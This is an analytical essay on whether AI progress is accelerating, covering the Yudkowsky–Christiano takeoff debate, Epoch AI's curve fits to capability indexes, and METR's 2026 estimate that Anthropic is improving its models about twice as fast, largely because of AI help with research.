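Yudkowsky rejected this in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). In his main scenario, "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". He accepts that weaker systems will come first, but doubts that a system with 95% of the technology must have even a tenth of the effect. For example, chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also expects regulation and slow adoption to keep intermediate AI from doubling the economy, however capable it is.

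Christiano argues, in response to the chimpanzee example, that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build machines, whereas AI developers will try to make each system as useful as possible. AI Impacts' finding that jumps are more common in less important features is consistent with this. Yudkowsky replies that, whatever evolution was selecting for, human evolution shows that a small change in design can produce a very large change in ability.

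Yudkowsky also argued that feedback can make a small improvement decisive. If each neutron in a reactor leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations. If the average is 1.001, it grows by about the same factor. The speed also depends on how long each generation takes, as it did in Fermi's reactor. If each generation of AI took a month, a multiplier of 1.001 would produce growth of only 1.2% a year. For a sudden takeoff, the multiplier would have to rise well above 1 quickly, or the generations would have to be very short.

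Past growth mostly fits Christiano's prediction. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the test to estimates of past world output. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years, and there was probably a similar exception between 10,000 and 4000 BCE. AI Impacts found no later exceptions, so even the Industrial Revolution was gradual by this standard. But both exceptions rest on the kind of ancient data that Garfinkel considers unreliable.

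A singularity could pass this test. On a simple hyperbola, the four-year doubling ends four years before the curve reaches infinity, and the first one-year doubling begins two years before. The test can distinguish gradual acceleration from a sudden jump, but not a singularity from other kinds of fast growth. Growth that rose to 19% a year and stayed there could also pass, because it would complete a four-year doubling and never begin a one-year doubling.

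Gradual progress in AI could also fail the test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI might grow steadily but remain too small a part of the economy to affect GDP until shortly before it dominates. Christiano replied with a simple model in which total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, the totals are:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
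|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. This path therefore barely passes the test, although growth rises from 7% to 100% in three years. If AI output quadrupled every year, total output would grow by only about 50% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the path would fail. Hanson's next growth mode, whose effect would increase more than 15-fold in a year, would probably fail by a wide margin.

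Christiano thought AI output was more than tripling each year at the time, but expected its effect on the economy to come more slowly because people and AI would do better together than separately, computers would take time to build, and investment could not keep growing so quickly. He nevertheless raised his estimate of the chance of failing the test from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability was for paths close to the boundary, with less than 10% for a very abrupt change. Results so close to the boundary could depend on how statisticians value AI research.

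A four-year doubling of world output would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's main scenario, because he expects GDP to stay on trend until the end. People who expect no singularity also predict ordinary growth, so GDP can't settle their disagreement with him in advance. Only earlier signs, such as the effect of AI on research, could help.

Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one nearer-term prediction they disagreed on. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at under 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. AI systems reached the gold standard in 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result. The outcome was about twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast, so on this evidence alone, someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one.

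Christiano had said that losing the bet might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, but that it would provide little evidence about extrapolating trends because there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that AI systems already performed at about gold-medal level before the competition. Christiano's forecast was wrong, but the gold medals did not break the trend.

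### More spending or better research?

When a trend line bends, its later course depends on what caused the bend. Suppose the effective computing power behind the best AI models depends on three factors: how much developers spend, how much computing each dollar buys, and how efficiently the algorithms use that computing. The table shows invented growth factors for one year.

| Situation | Spending | Computing per dollar | Algorithms | Total growth |
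|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 2 | 1.4 | 3 | 8.4-fold |
| Spending speeds up | 3 | 1.4 | 3 | 12.6-fold |
| Algorithms speed up | 2 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 12.6-fold |
| Spending then levels off, old algorithm growth | 1 | 1.4 | 3 | 4.2-fold |
| Spending then levels off, faster algorithm growth | 1 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 6.3-fold |

Faster growth in spending produces exactly the same bend as faster algorithmic progress, but spending cannot triple every year for long. If it started at $100 billion, it would reach $8.1 trillion after four years, about a quarter of US GDP. Once spending levelled off, total growth would fall to 4.2-fold a year, half the old rate. An upward bend caused by spending is therefore a reason to expect a downward bend later.

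Faster algorithmic progress doesn't prove that AI is improving AI, because developers might have hired more people or bought more chips for experiments. If research effort and the rate of algorithmic progress rise in the same proportion, the returns to research haven't changed, and people could still be doing nearly all the work. To credit AI with the speedup, we would need to see algorithms improving faster than the growth in staff and experiments can explain.

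Even then, AI's help might speed up progress only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues found that this help was rising but still too small to sustain an acceleration. Repeating their measurement with each new generation of models would reveal a strengthening feedback loop sooner than GDP would.

A slowdown in spending would be a useful natural experiment. If progress slowed soon after spending and hiring stopped growing, their growth had probably been driving it. If progress kept its pace for several years, AI's contribution to research would be a much better explanation. One year would not be enough, because data centres already paid for keep coming into use after new orders stop. Comparing two companies with similar staff and chips could also help. If only one used a much stronger internal model for its research, a steadily widening gap in algorithmic efficiency would be evidence of feedback,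 although the leader might simply have better researchers.

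## Have the trends in AI capability bent?

The trend in AI capability bent upward in 2024. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise 90% faster in April of that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025, and METR now thinks the company is improving them about twice as fast as before. Researchers disagree about the cause, which matters for forecasts because gains from larger models or a new training method may run out, whereas AI's help with research could grow as AI improves.

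### Eight curves for four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looks for a bend in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematical ability, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. Epoch AI built the last two indexes with the same kind of S-shaped formula as the ECI.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score, t is time and the other letters are constants.

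| Curve | Formula | Slope over time |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Can jump and change once |
| Line with a possible bend | Two joined lines if the data support them | Changes at most once |
| Logarithmic acceleration | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
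| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

If each index point multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, a rising slope on any of these measures means the horizon is growing faster than exponentially. If the logarithm of the horizon follows the exponential curve, the horizon itself follows a double exponential, like the one Kurzweil fitted to computing.

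Epoch AI judged the curves by how accurately they forecast. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. It then added the next model to the fit and predicted again, repeating this for each new model. It squared the errors before averaging them, so one miss of four points counted as much as sixteen misses of one point. The main test covered predictions up to six months ahead.

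A faster pace of releases can look like faster progress. Epoch AI therefore repeated the tests with daily values interpolated between record-setting models, and again with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also left out small parts of the data to see whether a different curve would perform best. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all accelerated. Across the three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on any single measure, several curves with a continually rising slope did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth law.

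The winning curve also had some help from hindsight. By April 2026 everyone knew that reasoning models had been important, and dividing models into these two groups is a little like testing for a break at a date picked from the chart. Scoring the curves on unseen data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI adds that the division is untidy, because companies also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer within the same few months. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.)

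Progress on WeirdML V2 had not accelerated, and a single line fitted the data best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies had not focused on training models for these conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so a bend would have been hard to detect. Still, the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works especially well. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

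### Time horizons at the end of the scale

METR originally estimated in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 131-day doubling time since 2023 is much shorter, and the essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

Its author suspects this pace is temporary. On the stricter 80% success standard, progress seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, surge as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and return to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model. That pattern would be closer to a one-time jump than a lasting change in slope.

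The newest time horizons are also the least reliable, because the best models now complete most of METR's tasks. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of eight-hour tasks, or four-to-one odds. If the odds halve each time the task length doubles, they are even at 32 hours, which is the model's time horizon. If the odds fall by only 30% with each doubling, the horizon is about 128 hours. To choose between these figures, METR needs many tasks longer than eight hours, which are expensive to create and to time with human experts.

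In February 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. The top of that interval is 16 times the bottom, a gap of four doublings, or nearly a year and a half of progress at the pace since 2023. Later models are stronger, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A bend in the last few points of the time-horizon chart is therefore weak evidence by itself that the trend has changed.

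### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the ECI, the AECI. According to the notes in *Epoch AI*, which are based on Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model, the AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

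In spring 2026, Mythos Preview scored well above the AECI trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis named for the size of the jump, suggested that Mythos might simply be a larger model. It belonged to a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models, and its training took around 10²⁷ operations, according to a guess in the analysis. If size explains the jump, later models might return to a slower pace. Anthropic might also have tuned Mythos more closely to its internal benchmarks than to the tests that Epoch AI runs.

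Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likewise treated Mythos as a single data point that might reflect an unusual increase in training compute. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored far below it, as one would expect if Mythos's score came from its size and Anthropic's underlying rate of progress hadn't changed.

Later models made it much less likely that capability had only jumped, without a change in slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a single jump at Mythos could still explain the public models, but not once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. As Anthropic added models during the autumn, estimates of the new slope rose from at least 1.5 times the old one to about 1.7 and then 1.9 times.

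A jump followed by a smaller change in slope remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) refitted the published scores and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, matched them quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from Mythos, raised the figure to 1.69. The smaller models also caught up, with Claude Opus 5.5 coming close to the line through the Mythos models, perhaps because Anthropic could train it on Mythos's output.

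The explanation based on size has also lost some support. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Mythos could be an exception, but the guess of 10²⁷ operations now looks doubtful.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

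METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the results, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises them.

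| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| AECI growth since October 2025, relative to March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth ratio with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Best overall guess for well-specified tasks | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Share of current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

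On dprkay's reading of the chart, the AECI now rises by about 29 points a year, so the old rate was about 15.

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an error. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so that including them makes earlier progress look too fast. The comparison period may also matter, because OpenAI's reasoning models were already raising the industry's best scores then, which left less room for the industry to accelerate again.

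METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration. AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can refit the AECI scores, as dprkay did, but they can't check the 80%. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also worked only from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

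Anthropic's own figures were similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the company's public risk report in August said AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A separate METR report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

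### Pretraining loss and capability scores

Companies train language models in two main stages, pretraining and then reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text outside its training data. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.904 is a perplexity of about 2.5.

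In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss that 13 models achieved on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that the figures would help competitors, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them. Anthropic's chief science officer responded with Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

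The OpenAI models in this table, which uses figures collected by the Japanese site oaoage in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), illustrate the problem:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points while the loss hardly moved, so someone who tracked only pretraining would have missed most of the progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points worse. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, a smaller gain.

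Then progress in pretraining sped up as well. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written with Tom Cunningham for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to OpenAI's loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

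OpenAI may partly have been catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. Two years of progress at the measured old rate would reduce loss by only 0.044, not nearly enough. But if OpenAI was having trouble with pretraining, the old rate was unusually slow and the backlog could have been much larger.

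The new line can't continue for long. A loss of 0.9 that fell by 0.156 a year would reach zero in less than six years, which is impossible because no model can predict every word of an unfamiliar text. Anthropic's loss may also be falling faster. 机器之心 reports that the loss of an internal model from November dropped sharply and that its capability score was well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable.

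### What made the lines steeper?

Reasoning models are the best explanation for the change in 2024. They were released around when the change began, the gains appeared on tasks where computers can check answers, and o1 far outscored GPT-4o despite having the same pretraining loss. AI agents were too weak at the time to have done much of the research.

The dispute is mainly about Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues that this may be the same change that OpenAI went through earlier. On the ordinary ECI, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same a year later. The industry's best scores mostly followed OpenAI's in the first period and Anthropic's in the second, which can give the impression that one process accelerated twice, even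 though neither company's rate of improvement quadrupled.

An industry's trend can bend upward when a faster-growing company takes the lead, even if no company's own growth accelerates. Todd gives AI revenue as an example. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share increased. Hanson's model of economic growth behaves the same way when he sums a slow sector and a fast one.

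The idea that Anthropic was late fits the public scores well, but it doesn't fully explain the timing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained seven points over its predecessor in early 2025 with almost no change in loss, so Anthropic was probably already benefiting from reinforcement learning months before its trend bent, though perhaps not yet using it on a large scale. One Anthropic researcher also preferred an explanation other than AI assistance, but the published assessment doesn't include it.

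Larger models can't explain much of the change in slope if METR is right that training compute didn't start growing faster. Benchmark tuning is harder to rule out, because AECI scores rest mostly on internal tests with clear answers, and METR is unsure how closely those scores track more general ability. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML V2 adds to that doubt, although the result predates most of the models in METR's comparison.

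There is strong direct evidence that AI has increased activity at AI companies, but weaker evidence that it has improved results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites OpenAI's figures, which show that researchers there used about ten times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) in November as in July, but that the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off.

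Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because a large benefit from AI at Anthropic should also appear at OpenAI. But a shortage of chips could limit the number of experiments even if AI made each one more useful. OpenAI's pretraining loss was also falling unusually fast in the same period.

Computing power for experiments is probably the most important rival cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the computing that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

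software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy them more chips. When labour and computing increase by the same factor, labour accounts for only 55% of the logarithmic change. Taking 55% of METR's 80% puts AI's share at 44%, and Tadepalli also puts it below half.

AI may still be important, since Anthropic might not have bought the extra chips without it. But growth in chip spending has to level off eventually, so progress is more likely to slow again if AI accounts for less of the speedup.

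### Forecasts from a doubled slope

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, thinks it points to much faster progress soon. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that software is only one source of capability. If software and training compute each supplied half of earlier growth, software must improve three times as fast for total growth to double while compute growth stays the same.

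Labour is in turn only one input to software research. If experiments matter as much as labour and their computing power stays on its old trend, tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much. The required labour keeps rising as faster research uses up the easier ideas, so Cotra guesses that AI must now be multiplying labour by about ten. Anthropic staff informally reported a multiple of about twelve.

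Tadepalli's argument would lower that figure a lot. With his exponents, tripling software progress through labour alone requires about 7.4 times as much labour, but tripling both labour and research compute is enough. The staff reports are also weak support. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their effect.

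Cotra then argues that faster progress produces better AI, which speeds up researchers further. If this compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The argument has some logic. The effect of a one-off boost to research wears off, so if AI is responsible for most of the acceleration and the new slope lasts, AI's contribution must be increasing.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, also shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The update's forecasters all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

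The speedup did arrive earlier than some careful forecasters expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that AI would double the pace of research inside companies only once time horizons reached about six months, which at the current rate would happen in early 2028.

If nostalgebraist is right, however, these forecasts extrapolate a change that is already over. Anthropic would continue along its steeper line, as OpenAI did after 2024, until another new method appeared or reinforcement learning stopped producing such large gains. METR's estimate of AI's contribution counts against this view, but the strongest evidence for that estimate is secret. The public data are much clearer evidence of some acceleration at Anthropic than of any particular cause.

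### A steeper line or a hyperbola?

The doubling of the slope, from 15 points a year to 29, is a clear break from the old trend. Scores now rise as much in one year as they previously did in nearly two. But hyperbolic growth requires the slope to keep doubling, at shorter and shorter intervals.

METR's two growth rates are averages over neighbouring periods, so both shapes can match them. Suppose the AECI is the logarithm of some underlying quantity, and that the quantity follows a simple hyperbola. To average about 15 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025 and 29 in the following year, it would have to reach infinity around September 2027. The paths differ sharply over the next few months:

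| Path | Slope in October 2026, points per year | Slope in April 2027 | Points gained between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old line | 15 | 15 | 8 |
| Steeper line | 29 | 29 | 15 |
| Simple hyperbola | 42 | 86 | 30 |

The hyperbola also implies that the slope rose from about 12 points a year in March 2024 to 21 in October 2025, then doubled by October 2026. This doesn't match nostalgebraist's description of the public scores as roughly straight before and after the break, although the data are sparse and noisy. But dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double. A series of lines, each steeper than the last, would be superexponential growth.

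One high score would not be enough to tell these paths apart, as the Mythos episode showed. The November internal model might lie on the steeper line, or it might lie above it, either because the slope is still rising or because of another one-off jump.

The end date also depends heavily on the estimated acceleration. With the ratio of 1.4 that METR found for all developers, the same calculation gives mid-2029 instead of September 2027. METR's full range runs from 1.1, which gives about 2039, to 2.9, which gives early 2027.
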